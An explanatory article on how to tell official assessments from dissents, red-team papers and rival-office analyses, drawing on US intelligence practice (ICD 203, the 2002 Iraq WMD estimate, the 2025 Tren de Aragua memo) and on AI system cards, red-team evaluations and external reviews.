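# Separating Dissenting and Red-Team Analyses from Official Assessments in Intelligence and AI Evaluation Reports

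## Official assessments, dissents and red-team analyses

An official assessment is a conclusion that a responsible body has approved and answers for. In US intelligence, that body may be a single agency or, for the most formal papers, all the agencies together, known as the Intelligence Community. In artificial intelligence (AI), it may be the company that built a model or a government institute that tested one. Other views often accompany the official one. An agency may disagree with the others, a team may be assigned to attack the conclusion, or another government office may read the same reports and write its own paper. These texts can look much alike, and someone who reads a single paragraph in a briefing or news story may not be able to tell whose view it is, or whether anyone holds it.

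Most of the confusion clears up once readers know who wrote the text, whether the writer's task was to give a best estimate or the strongest adverse case, and who approved the result. Analysts giving a best estimate try to get the likelihoods right, while a team making the strongest adverse case looks for the worst outcome the evidence allows and can do that job very well even if the outcome is improbable.

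### How an intelligence assessment becomes official

Intelligence agencies collect raw material such as intercepted calls, satellite pictures and informants' reports. Analysts weigh this material, reach a judgment and write it up for policymakers as finished intelligence. US agencies produce thousands of assessments a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011), a guide for members of Congress. The most authoritative are the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs).

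An NIE becomes official through coordination, in which agencies review a draft and either agree on its wording or register disagreement. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, runs the process. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agencies first receive terms of reference, which set out the main issues and who will draft the estimate. One or more analysts write the draft, and senior officials from all the agencies then coordinate it, which can take a long time. Finally, the heads of the relevant agencies and the Director formally consider it. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* explains that during coordination, agency representatives go through the full text line by line, attach a confidence level to each key judgment, and check the quality of the sources with the people who collected them.

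From this process, the reader can conclude that many people with access to the evidence had a chance to object, but not that they all agreed or were right. John McLaughlin, who oversaw the estimates as deputy director of central intelligence, told the 9/11 Commission's staff that negotiation waters down judgments. The final conclusions are the official position of the Director of National Intelligence, even when the text or a footnote includes another agency's contrary view.

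### Four kinds of contrary view

Some contrary views come from the same analysts who wrote the assessment. Analysts who see troops gathering near a border may judge that the troops are on exercise, but still set out the case for an invasion and explain why they find it weaker. The US term for this is analysis of alternatives, and *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), makes it an ordinary duty of analysts. The rival hypothesis appears in the same product as the main judgment, and the analysts tell the reader how the two compare.

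A dissent is a sincere disagreement by a party entitled to take part in the assessment or review it. The dissenting agency has seen the draft and has usually argued against it. The issuing body prints the dissent without adopting it. According to a declassified CIA description of the estimates process, any member of the intelligence community has the right to dissent explicitly from any or all parts of an estimate. An older paper in the CIA archive refers to "the usual footnote of dissent", which suggests that dissents were routine.

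A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan, judgment or system, or to argue the opposing case, whether or not its members believe what they argue. In January 1974, a few months after US intelligence had failed to foresee the October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, General Daniel Graham distinguished this kind of assigned opposition from sincere dissent. Graham was responsible for community affairs under the director of central intelligence. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) recounts his suggestions. Graham thought that where agencies already disagreed, the dissenters could in effect serve as devil's advocates. For the estimates that passed unanimously year after year, he proposed that the drafters add an "artificial" dissent in an annex and clearly label it as an artificial position.

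In a staff study later that year, some of his colleagues said that the role drives a person towards ever more extreme positions, partly because everyone in the room knows he is playing a part. One senior officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with such a paper, apart from worry, when the agencies had no reason to think the devil's advocate correct. Both objections are partly fair. They are strong reasons not to read an assigned argument as a forecast, but much weaker reasons not to use it to find flaws in an existing forecast. Even one of the sceptics, a former estimates official, wanted a worst-case analysis wherever an error in the majority view would seriously harm US interests. The initiative produced no standing office at the time, though the intelligence community did create one, the Red Cell, after the attacks of September 2001.

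The last kind is an assessment by an office that has no authority to speak for the whole body, however capable and sincere its staff may be. In 2002 the Pentagon's policy office, under Douglas Feith, prepared and circulated its own analysis of relations between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and some of its conclusions conflicted with the consensus of the intelligence agencies. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008) records a February 2007 hearing at which Thomas Gimble, the Defense Department's acting inspector general, told senators that the work was neither illegal nor unauthorised, but was inappropriate. He said that some of the products did not clearly show how they differed from the consensus, and that some appeared as intelligence products.

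The Pentagon argued, in effect, that Gimble had miscategorized the work. The New York Sun's *Pre-War Intel Inappropriate but not Illegal* reported that Eric Edelman, Feith's successor, called the work "an exercise in alternative thinking", a critique of the agencies' reporting for policy purposes. Feith denied producing "alternative intelligence assessments", according to the broadcaster VOA.

The word "alternative" is ambiguous here. Gimble used it for an assessment that competed with the official one, and Edelman for something closer to a red-team critique. Marchio's "alternative analysis" includes devil's advocacy, red teams and simply weighing different hypotheses. It is more helpful to reserve "alternative analysis" for a separate product, often assigned, that develops a view other than the prevailing one, and to call the weighing of hypotheses within an ordinary product "analysis of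 alternatives".

| Kind of view | Author | Task | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival hypothesis inside a product | The analysts who wrote the main judgment | Best estimate, with the other explanations weighed against it | The issuing body approves the whole product |
| Dissent | A party entitled to take part or review | Best estimate, with a different result | The dissenter stands behind the view; the issuing body only prints it |
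| Red-team analysis | A group with an assignment | Strongest adverse case | A sponsor may approve its release without adopting its conclusion |
| Assessment by an office that cannot speak for the whole body | That office's own staff | Usually a best estimate, sometimes a critique | The office or its superiors, but not the wider body |

The distinctions in these columns affect how a reader should act on a report. Suppose a minister reads the sentence "Northland will close the strait before June." If it is the main judgment of a coordinated estimate, the agencies expect a closure and the minister should start planning for one. If it comes from the passage on rival hypotheses, the agencies thought a closure less likely than an open strait, and the minister should check how much less likely and what signs would change the ranking.

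Suppose instead that the sentence is the navy's dissent. One agency with access to the shared evidence believes it, and since that agency specialises in ships, its view may deserve more weight than a count of agencies would give it. If the sentence comes from a red-team paper, it is not evidence that anyone believes it, and "will" does not express a probability, because the team's orders were to build the best case for a closure. The minister can still learn a good deal by examining the steps in the argument, such as whether Northland has enough mines and could survive the loss of its own trade, and checking whether the official estimate addresses each one. If the paper came from the trade ministry, its author may be quite certain, but nobody with other evidence has had the chance to object, so a sensible minister would call the intelligence agencies before doing anything else.

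### The AI documents and their authors

In AI, the official assessment usually comes from the company whose product is being assessed, and it appears in system cards and risk reports. A developer uses a system card to report a model's tests, safeguards and safety conclusions at release. It uses a risk report to argue for an overall level of risk from one or more of its models. The company approves both documents and is accountable for them.

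A red-team result is often a passage or table inside one of those documents, though the testers sometimes publish it separately. It comes from an adversarial evaluation, a test that searches for ways to make an AI system fail or cause harm rather than measuring its typical behaviour. Unlike a devil's advocate in intelligence work, who produces an argument that may be entirely wrong, a tester who gets a model to give out dangerous instructions has documented something the model actually did, and no one can dismiss it as role-play. However, the tester has not established how often ordinary users would encounter the same behaviour or how much harm would follow.

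*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms that help to distinguish those claims. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and an incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. Red-teamers mostly find flaws, and a newspaper that reports a flaw as an incident misstates the finding.

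An external review is an outside body's written judgment of a developer's risk report, its evidence and its redactions. It is the closest thing in AI to a dissent because the reviewer gives a sincere view and has access to the process, although the reviewer may agree with the company. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also report on companies' models. These reports are official accounts of the institute's own findings, but the institute does not answer for the company's conclusion that a model is safe to release.

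Evaluators differ in how closely they are tied to the developer. In-house evaluators are its employees. Contracted evaluators work for an outside organisation but test under an agreement with the developer, which may provide money, early access or both. Independent evaluators have no such agreement and generally test the public product. People use "third-party" loosely for both contracted and independent evaluators. Employees can often examine a model before release, which independent researchers usually cannot do, but independent researchers do not need the developer's approval for what they write. A government institute can be contracted or independent, depending on whether it tested a model that the developer lent it on terms or a public one.

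### Two opposite errors

Readers can mistake an unofficial view for the official one. Gimble complained about this in the Pentagon briefings, and it can also happen unintentionally. The Congressional Research Service warned that people outside the process might misread how an estimate presents its main and alternate views, and that politicians in a debate might pick whichever view suited them. The AI equivalent would be a news story that reports a red team's worst result as the company's own finding about everyday use.

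Official assessments can also go wrong because a dissent never reaches them. William Colby, the director of central intelligence in 1973, drew that lesson from the October war. Marchio quotes him ordering his staff to find regular ways to keep managers' decisions and the pull of consensus from burying serious disagreement. In AI, the obstacles are often more practical. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve systems for reporting flaws and incidents and found that many researchers did not know which channels existed. Only three of the twelve accepted anonymous reports. Organisations that receive a report do not pass it on by default, so a researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to notify each company herself, and any company she misses may never hear of it.

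Fixing either error can make the other worse. Circulating only approved text prevents readers from mistaking a stray paper for the official view, but it also keeps dissents from reaching them. Circulating everything lets dissents through, along with much that no one has checked. Graham's labelled annex was meant to let a dissent circulate without being mistaken for the official view. The staff study of November 1974 listed many other forms that a formal challenge might take. It reported that the managers in charge of producing intelligence were generally most willing to accept the forms least likely to have any real effect.

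## What US analytic standards require of an intelligence product

US intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which has rules on rival explanations, contrary evidence and disagreements between agencies, but none on how to print a dissent or label a red-team paper. An agency that wants to keep such views distinct from its official assessment has to work out its own method.

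### From the 2004 Act to the current directive

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces the directive to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, after which the U.S. Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. Thomas Fingar, who led the reforms of analysis under the Act, doubted the thinking behind it. He wrote in *IRTPA Transforming Analysis* that the law partly reflected a narrative in which bad intelligence had caused policy errors.

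Section 1017 of the Act requires the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out alternative analysis "as appropriate". The section gives "red-team analysis" as the common name for this work. Under section 1019, which Counsel Stack's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* reproduces in part, the Director must also assign someone to ensure that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. That person may oversee analysis in general but may not help to produce any particular product, which prevents reviewers from evaluating their own work. Section 1020 requires the Director to name someone, known as the analytic ombuds, whom analysts can approach about politicisation, bias or poor method.

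Director Mike McConnell issued the first version of the directive on June 21, 2007, according to *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*, a notice from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). James Clapper signed its replacement, which is still the main text, on January 2, 2015. An amendment of December 21, 2022 put the ombuds at ODNI in charge of a network of ombuds across the agencies. Another, probably from June 2023, requires agency heads to ensure analysts receive annual training in the standards. Neither amendment concerned disagreement.

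There is no known revision from 2025 or 2026, although one may be coming. In April 2026, ODNI's list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included the directive, under a notice that all such policies were under review "for compliance with Executive direction". The FAS list of *Intelligence Community Directives* still gave the 2015 date in July 2026, but this is weak evidence against a revision because the list also omits the 2022 amendment. In 2024, McMahon proposed a new paragraph that would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own judgment and explain their reasoning, but no published version of the directive includes it.

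### The standards that bear on disagreement

The directive contains nine numbered "tradecraft standards". Under Standard 3, analysts should make clear which of their statements are intelligence information, which are assumptions and which are judgments. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team watches a suspected spy drive through stop lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and pull over. An analyst who writes that the suspect drove "evasively" adds an interpretation to these observations, and a reader who sees only that word cannot tell that a lost or careless driver might have done the same things.

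When an argument depends on one assumption, the analysts should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. This helps readers understand a dissent, because two agencies can accept every intercept and photograph in a paper and still reach opposite conclusions if they assume different things about what a foreign leader wants.

Standard 4 requires analysis of alternatives. According to the directive, this is particularly important when the main judgment is very uncertain, the subject is complex, or an unlikely event would have large effects. Analysts should also name signs that would make an alternative more or less likely. For example, analysts who expect Northland to leave its strait open might tell the minister that a closure would become more likely if Northland moved naval mines out of storage.

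The directive asks analysts to address factors such as an alternative's assumptions, likelihood "or" implications, so an analyst can comply by describing an alternative at length without indicating how likely it is. McMahon, who was working out what an AI tool would have to do to comply, interprets the duty more strictly. In his view, the tool must explain why the alternative was less persuasive than the main judgment, and whether the weakness lay in the evidence, the assumptions or the analysis. That would serve readers better than an unranked list of possibilities, but the directive does not require it.

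Under standard 6, a product should open with a clear main message, drawn from all its judgments if it has several. The product should also acknowledge significant information for and against those judgments. In a disputed paper, the opening message will normally be the majority's, and the contrary information can appear many pages later without breaching the standard. A busy official may read only the opening and miss that information.

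Standard 7 is mostly about consistency over time. Analysts should tell readers whether a major judgment is new, unchanged or different from what they published before, and explain any change. Only the last sentence of the standard concerns disagreement between agencies. It calls for significant differences in judgment, "such as between two IC analytic elements", to be fully considered and brought to the attention of "customers", the officials who use the intelligence. This sentence is easy to miss because the directive's heading for the standard mentions only change and consistency. ODNI's *Objectivity*, an archived public summary of the standards, includes the duty in its heading.

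### What the text leaves open

The last sentence of standard 7 does not specify who must inform customers, or where. An agency could print the other agency's view beside its own, put it in a footnote, mention it in a briefing, or leave the dissenters to send their own paper. "Significant" is also undefined, and the drafters whose judgment is in dispute will often decide whether a difference is significant. National Intelligence Estimates have their own conventions for recording dissents, but the directive also covers the many ordinary products that never go through that process.

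The words "such as" leave room for more than disagreements between agencies. Two teams inside one agency that disagree strongly could reasonably claim that the standard protects them too. They would have a harder time proving a breach, since the four standards rely almost entirely on "should". The directive uses "must" for the choice of probability terms and for the broader duty of objectivity, which requires analysts to consider alternative perspectives and contrary information.

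Those terms can make two assessments appear to disagree when they do not. In the American table, "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 per cent. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment publishes a separate scale, on which "likely" runs from about 55 to 75 per cent and "realistic possibility" from about 40 to 50 per cent. An official comparing an American paper with a British one therefore has to check the scales before concluding that the allies disagree. Practitioners have given such differences some attention. A February 2020 meeting, the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020), examined how US agencies, companies, academics and partners in the Five Eyes alliance, which includes Britain, implement analytic standards.

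The directive does not mention red teams or devil's advocates. Standard 4 covers weighing alternatives within a product, but none of the nine standards covers the separate, assigned work that Congress had in mind in section 1017. Whether and how the standards apply to such work depends on a clause near the start of the directive.

### A memo written to provoke

Suppose a team is told to jolt officials who have stopped thinking about Northland, and writes a two-page memo titled "Northland closes the strait". It would be hard to defend exempting the memo from the analytic standards on the grounds that it is meant to provoke rather than inform. The directive requires agencies to apply the standards to each analytic product "in a manner appropriate to its purpose", and also to its sources, deadline and customers, so purpose affects how the standards apply. But the directive goes on to require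 that all analytic products be consistent with them.

On a more reasonable reading, the team can argue one side, because that is the assignment, and need not repeat the official estimate's comparison of alternatives if it tells readers where to find it. But it should still separate facts from assumptions. If the scenario works only when Northland's leaders do not care about their own trade, the team should say so. It should also mention serious contrary evidence, though one sentence may be enough ("Northland has not moved any mines"), and tell readers that the memo departs from the published assessment.

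Writers must also be careful with words that express probability. The directive defines "likely" numerically, so a writer who uses it for effect while privately putting the odds at one in ten misinforms the reader.

Standard 5 adds that the memo should be useful to its customer. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* criticizes the placement of this duty, fifth of nine and on the sixth page of an eight-page document, because analysts may conclude that it is not a primary concern. Usefulness matters a great deal for a provocation. Even if its scenario is improbable, the memo is useful if it gives the minister something to check, such as whether the navy could clear mines in time, rather than merely frightening him.

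The best argument for a label comes from standard 8, on accuracy, under which the message a customer receives "should be the one the analyst intended to send". If analysts write a memo to test the official view and the minister reads it as a forecast, the memo fails this standard even if every fact in it is correct. The simplest way to comply would be to state the memo's purpose at the top. The directive does not require this, however, and an agency could argue that a covering note or the team's known role was enough.

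An agency could also deny that the memo is an "analytic product", a term the directive leaves undefined. The directive applies only to the intelligence agencies and any bodies formally added to them, so it would not automatically cover a policy office like the one that wrote the Pentagon's 2002 papers on Iraq and al-Qaeda.

### Reviews, complaints and missing figures

Each agency must evaluate its own products against the standards and report the results to ODNI every year. ODNI also runs reviews across all the agencies, choosing particular regions or subjects each year, and says it evaluates hundreds of products.

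Analysts with a complaint can go to an ombuds. ODNI's ombuds must be a senior executive with no other job in the office, and can counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries. Those powers do not include adding a dissent to a paper or withdrawing a paper that omits one. An analyst at another agency must first use that agency's procedures, unless she believes they will not keep her complaint confidential.

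Agencies' arrangements for applying the standards can be modest. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) covered the Army, Navy and Marine Corps intelligence centres and US Cyber Command. At all four, the ombuds also had other duties. The three service centres evaluated products at a reduced level during the pandemic. Cyber Command, which is not formally part of the Intelligence Community and had no firm obligation to hold evaluations, held none between March 2020 and March 2023. New analysts at the service centres and military analysts at Cyber Command received no training in the standards during the pandemic, and an analyst who has never learned about standard 7 is unlikely to notice when a draft breaches it.

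There appear to be no public figures on how often products meet standard 4 or standard 7. The Inspector General's report counts product reviews at the four organisations, but the count is redacted in the public version. According to a note beside it, no minimum number or percentage is required. The Defense Intelligence Agency's inspector general finished a similar review of that agency in March 2023. *Evaluation of Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2023), the public notice, states that the final report made one recommendation but does not describe it. Outsiders can therefore find out what the rules are, but not whether disagreements reach customers more often than they did before 2007.

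A December 2025 law ended the annual briefing to the congressional intelligence committees on ODNI's product reviews, although the directive still requires officials to prepare findings for Congress. The law also introduced an annual survey of analytic objectivity across the agencies. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that carries the US Code, agency heads must encourage staff to take part. ODNI already surveyed analysts, so the main effect is to make the survey harder to drop. Until December 2027, ODNI must also send Congress a yearly report on the number and themes of complaints to the ombuds, with a list of the products concerned.

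The CIA's ombuds also runs an annual survey. Outside the Beltway's *CIA Concerns* (2026) quotes a July 2026 article in The Atlantic by Shane Harris, who reported that the number of CIA employees worried about political influence on analysis had risen significantly since Donald Trump returned to office. The survey is voluntary and its results are not public. Harris relied on people familiar with the results and could not establish how many employees had responded, so the size of the problem remains uncertain.

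Leaders can also invoke objectivity against work that has already gone through the normal process. In February 2026 John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, ordered the agency to retract or revise 19 reports after the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel from outside the agencies, reviewed hundreds. The CIA said it was correcting bias. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, a former senior intelligence officer examined the three reports that the agency released in redacted form. He found clear judgments, cited reporting and no policy advice, and concluded that the agency had not made its case. Three reports are too few to judge the other 16. Both sides appealed to objectivity, however, and the directive does not give the ombuds power to overrule a director.

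Oversight across the agencies depends partly on ODNI's standing, which is unsettled. Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) reported in October that ODNI's head of analysis, Trent Maul, was gaining authority while the office's relations with the CIA and the White House remained tense.

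## How intelligence estimates record dissent

The analytic standards do not specify how a National Intelligence Estimate should present an agency's dissent, so the clearest guide to the practice is the estimates themselves. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons is especially useful because the government later released its main judgments with the dissents included, and anyone can compare them with the version the public received before the war.

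### From an objection to a printed dissent

Agencies can settle an objection during coordination by changing the wording. Suppose a draft reads "Northland will close the strait" and the navy thinks this is too strong. The other agencies may agree to "will probably close", and the reader will not learn that anyone objected. If the other agencies refuse, the drafters can attribute the sentence to "most agencies". The reader then knows that someone disagrees, but not who or why.

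The navy can also ask for a sentence or a longer passage of its own. The agency heads consider the text last, and each can then accept the majority's wording or support a dissent.

The 2002 estimate gives an idea of what a dissenting agency has to supply. Each dissent is in the name of a senior official who answered for it: the Assistant Secretary of State for Intelligence and Research for the State Department, and the director of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance for the Air Force. The dissenters also made clear which judgment they disputed and how much of it they accepted. They did not have to offer a complete rival forecast, and the State Department's bureau openly declined to give one.

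### The dissents in the 2002 Iraq estimate

In September 2002, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, for an estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Congress was due to vote the next month on a resolution authorising war. Estimates often take months, but the agencies finished this one in weeks, according to *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, a Los Angeles Times account of the committee's 2004 report on prewar intelligence.

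Most of the document is still hard to study. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group that collects declassified records, requested the whole estimate and received 93 pages, only 14 of which contained text. Almost all of that text had already been published in July 2003, when the White House released the key judgments, the summary at the front that busy officials are most likely to read.

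National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) opens by concluding that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. A bracketed note at the end of the first paragraph directs the reader to an "INR alternative view", from the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research. Two paragraphs later, the document presents the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme as "the view of most agencies".

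Much of the nuclear argument concerned high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies believed Iraq wanted them as rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for use in a bomb. They described the tubes, along with Iraq's attempts to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, as "compelling evidence" of a revived enrichment effort. The Department of Energy's dissent follows immediately in brackets. The department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but assessed that the tubes were probably not part of it.

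INR's dissent went further and has its own heading at the end of the key judgments. The bureau believed Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep and acquire the relevant capabilities, but it did not find a compelling case for an "integrated and comprehensive" programme. It therefore refused to say when such a programme had begun or when Iraq might have a bomb.

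INR accepted the judgment of Energy's technical experts that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, and thought it far more likely that Iraq wanted them for artillery rockets. It also cited the very large quantities, the way the Iraqis had tested the tubes, and their unusual lack of secrecy when buying them.

A reader who only counted dissents would therefore have misunderstood the disagreement, because Energy and INR agreed about the tubes but not about the programme. If Energy was right about the tubes, its belief in a nuclear revival had to rest on the remaining evidence, such as the magnets and machine tools. In an annex, INR considered some of those purchases ambiguous. It also noted that efforts to buy industrial equipment had begun well before UN inspectors left in December 1998, the point at which most agencies thought the revival had started.

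Most agencies thought Iraq was developing an unmanned aircraft, probably to deliver biological weapons. The Air Force's intelligence director dissented. He thought the aircraft's small size strongly suggested reconnaissance, although he conceded that any unmanned aircraft could in principle carry chemical or biological agents. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, which preserves the original layout, shows his view in a sub-point below a bullet on the threat unmanned aircraft might pose to Iraq's neighbours and the United States. His dissent is part of the main text of the key judgments, although people often call it a footnote.

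The Air Force had expertise because it operated most of the American military's drones. After the invasion, CBS News reported that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency stood by their view of the Iraqi aircraft.

INR's doubts about uranium from Africa were much harder to find. Page 24 of the estimate contains a foreign government's report that Niger planned to send Iraq several tons of uranium, probably in the refined form called yellowcake. The drafters wrote that they did not know the status of the arrangement. INR's view that the claims about Africa were "highly dubious" appears on page 84, at the end of an annex passage about aluminium tubes, where someone looking up uranium would have had little reason to go.

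The list of confidence levels had a similar weakness. It included a reference to INR's view beside the "moderate confidence" judgment that Iraq was likely to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. It had none beside the "high confidence" judgment that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its weapons programmes, including the nuclear one. Readers could not tell how a single confidence level applied to agencies that disagreed.

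A presidential inquiry, the WMD Commission, later found that the estimate's main conclusions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on drones "were all wrong". The dissenters had been closer to the truth on the subjects they contested. However, the released key judgments contain no dissent from the claims that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The agencies shared that mistake, so there was no disagreement for the procedure to record.

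### How the White Paper lost the dissents

Few people outside government could read the classified estimate in 2002. The public could instead read CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), an unclassified White Paper published that October. Its key judgments closely follow the estimate's, often word for word, but do not name any dissenting agency.

| Disputed judgment | Where the dissent appears in the estimate | Treatment in the White Paper |
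|---|---|---|
| Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme | INR's headed passage, with a reference to it in the first paragraph | "Most analysts" hold the majority view; INR's passage is missing |
| The tubes are for centrifuges | Energy's sentence beside the claim; INR's reasons in its own passage | "Some believe" the tubes are for conventional weapons |
| The drone is for biological attack | The Air Force's sub-point, with a reason | "Most analysts believe" it; the Air Force's view and reason are missing |
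| Iraq sought uranium in Africa | INR's doubt on page 84, sixty pages after the claim | The nuclear section omits both the claim and the doubt |

The change from "most agencies" to "most analysts" obscured the fact that the State Department's intelligence bureau had formally rejected the conclusion. Analysts often differ among themselves, so a reader could easily have pictured a few sceptics scattered across the government. On the tubes, "some" included the Energy Department's technical experts, and a careful reader might have trusted their opinion on centrifuges over that of a larger number of generalists.

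The Los Angeles Times reported that the Senate committee criticised the White Paper for omitting the dissent of the agency with primary responsibility for analysing drone technology. The words "most analysts believe" in its drone passage do hint at disagreement, and the corresponding headline judgment in the classified estimate lacks them. But the hint was of little use because the passage left out the Air Force's name and its argument about size. President Bush cited the danger of Iraqi drones in a televised speech that month, and Colin Powell, the secretary of state, discussed them at the United Nations the following February.

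The committee also found that the White Paper left out many of the majority's caveats. In the estimate, the agencies admitted they had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile before guessing its size. The White Paper's key judgments repeated the guess without the admission. The paper also omitted phrases such as "we assess", so judgments appeared as statements of fact. One passage added a warning that Iraq might use biological weapons "against the US Homeland". According to a committee aide, neither Tenet nor Stuart Cohen, who had overseen the estimate, could say who had added it.

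Intelligence officials told the committee's staff that they had removed "we" for stylistic reasons, because they expected the White Paper to represent the whole government. This may explain the missing pronoun, but not the missing admission about chemical weapons or the added warning. Secrecy was not an obvious reason to hide the dissenters' names either, since the White House released them nine months later, although by then the war had made some information less sensitive.

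The White Paper's history may also partly explain the differences. Work on it began in May 2002 at the request of the National Security Council, months before Congress asked for an estimate, and the National Security Archive has a draft from July. Officials later merged this paper with declassified parts of the estimate, so some differences may have come from the older draft rather than from someone deleting a dissent. After a year of investigation, the committee's staff still did not know exactly how the differences had arisen. The effect on the public was the same either way, and Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said that the changes all went "in one direction, toward a more dangerous scenario".

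Classified documents can also repeat a disputed claim from an estimate without the dissent. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that INR's doubts about African uranium were missing from some later papers, including the CIA's analysis of Iraq's December 2002 declaration of its weapons programmes.

### Changes after 2002

Later estimates explained their conventions more fully. The released key judgments of the November 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme include a guide to probability terms and confidence levels, as well as a table comparing the new judgments with those of 2005. Dissents still appeared beside the claims they qualified. INR, for instance, gave a later date than the other agencies for when Iran might have enough enriched uranium for a weapon, and its view appears in brackets after theirs.

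The 2007 text also recorded differences in confidence. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that a halt in certain activities meant Iran had stopped its entire weapons programme. Recording these differences is more informative than giving a single confidence level for everyone, because agencies can reach the same conclusion while viewing the evidence very differently.

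These changes made dissents easier to interpret but did not standardize their layout. An agency's view could still appear as a bracketed sentence in one paper and as a passage with its own heading in another.

### The FBI and the Tren de Aragua memorandum

A 2025 dispute over the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua shows how a partial dissent works outside a full estimate. On March 15, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, an eighteenth-century law that lets the government remove citizens of a hostile country during a war or invasion. He claimed that Nicolás Maduro's government was directing the gang.

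The National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (April 7, 2025) is a "sense of the community" memorandum, a coordinated paper that normally takes about a month to produce. FactCheck.org's *Intelligence Memo Undercuts Trump's Immigration Argument* quotes its main judgment that the Maduro government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its movement to, or operations in, the United States.

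FBI analysts began their dissent by accepting "the above assessment", but they also thought that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies in several countries, including the United States. They believed the officials did this to advance "what they see as the Maduro regime's goal" of destabilising governments. CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* quotes the FBI's full sentence, and its wording matches FactCheck.org's.

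It is unclear whether "they" means the officials or the FBI's analysts. If it means the officials, they may have been acting on their own idea of what Maduro wanted. If it means the analysts, the FBI itself was attributing the goal to his government. The difference bears directly on whether the government was behind the gang's activities. Either way, the FBI had accepted the judgment that the government was not directing the gang's operations in the United States.

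The disagreement was mainly about sources. The FBI gave weight to interviews with detained migrants, while most other agencies did not find it credible that Venezuelan leaders were directing or enabling the gang's migration. The drafters warned that detainees might invent information to reduce their punishment. In her CSIS analysis, Emily Harding noted that the memorandum devotes half a page to how the analysts evaluated such sources and lists signs that would change their view. She also observed that agencies tend to overvalue intelligence they have collected themselves. An ODNI official, however, told FactCheck.org that the FBI's domestic investigations made its information the most robust.

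The memorandum's drafters printed the FBI's view, and the FBI agreed with their main judgment. Even so, an opinion piece, The American Spectator's *US Intelligence Downplays Maduro Partnership With Tren De Aragua*, accused them of playing down the gang's links to Maduro's government and contradicting the FBI. The FBI's position became harder to follow once people used it outside the memorandum. In a separate report, the FBI forecast that Venezuelan officials would likely try to use gang members against Maduro's critics in the United States. On April 29, Trump turned this forecast about what some officials might attempt into a claim about past action, telling an audience that the FBI had assessed that the foreign regime had "sent" the gangs.

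The same problem arose in court. In the ACLU's *Petitioners-Appellants' Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025), lawyers for Venezuelan detainees said the government had relied heavily on an FBI report without submitting the "contrary assessment" of 17 other agencies. They asked the appeals court to add the memorandum to the record. The lawyers had good reason to emphasise the conflict, and the word "contrary" leaves out how much of that assessment the FBI accepted. But judges who saw only the FBI report would not have known that most agencies distrusted the kind of evidence the FBI had relied on.

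Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, did not defend the memorandum's conclusion either. On April 21, before its release, she wrote that her office "fully supports" the assessment that the gang was acting with the Maduro government's support. Her acting chief of staff, Joe Kent, had earlier asked for a rewrite so that the document would not be "used against the DNI or POTUS", according to leaked emails described in the CSIS analysis. An ODNI spokesperson called the press report on the emails false. As Harding points out, Kent could legitimately have asked analysts to consider new evidence. However, protecting officials from embarrassment is not an analytical reason to change a judgment. The main conclusion survived, so the coordinated memorandum recorded both the majority view, which intelligence leaders disliked, and the FBI's partial disagreement.

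### COVID-19 and judgments without a single answer

Sometimes the agencies are too divided for one view to serve as the main text. ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* reported in August 2021 that the agencies remained "divided on the most likely origin" of the pandemic. All of them considered both natural exposure to an infected animal and a laboratory-associated incident plausible.

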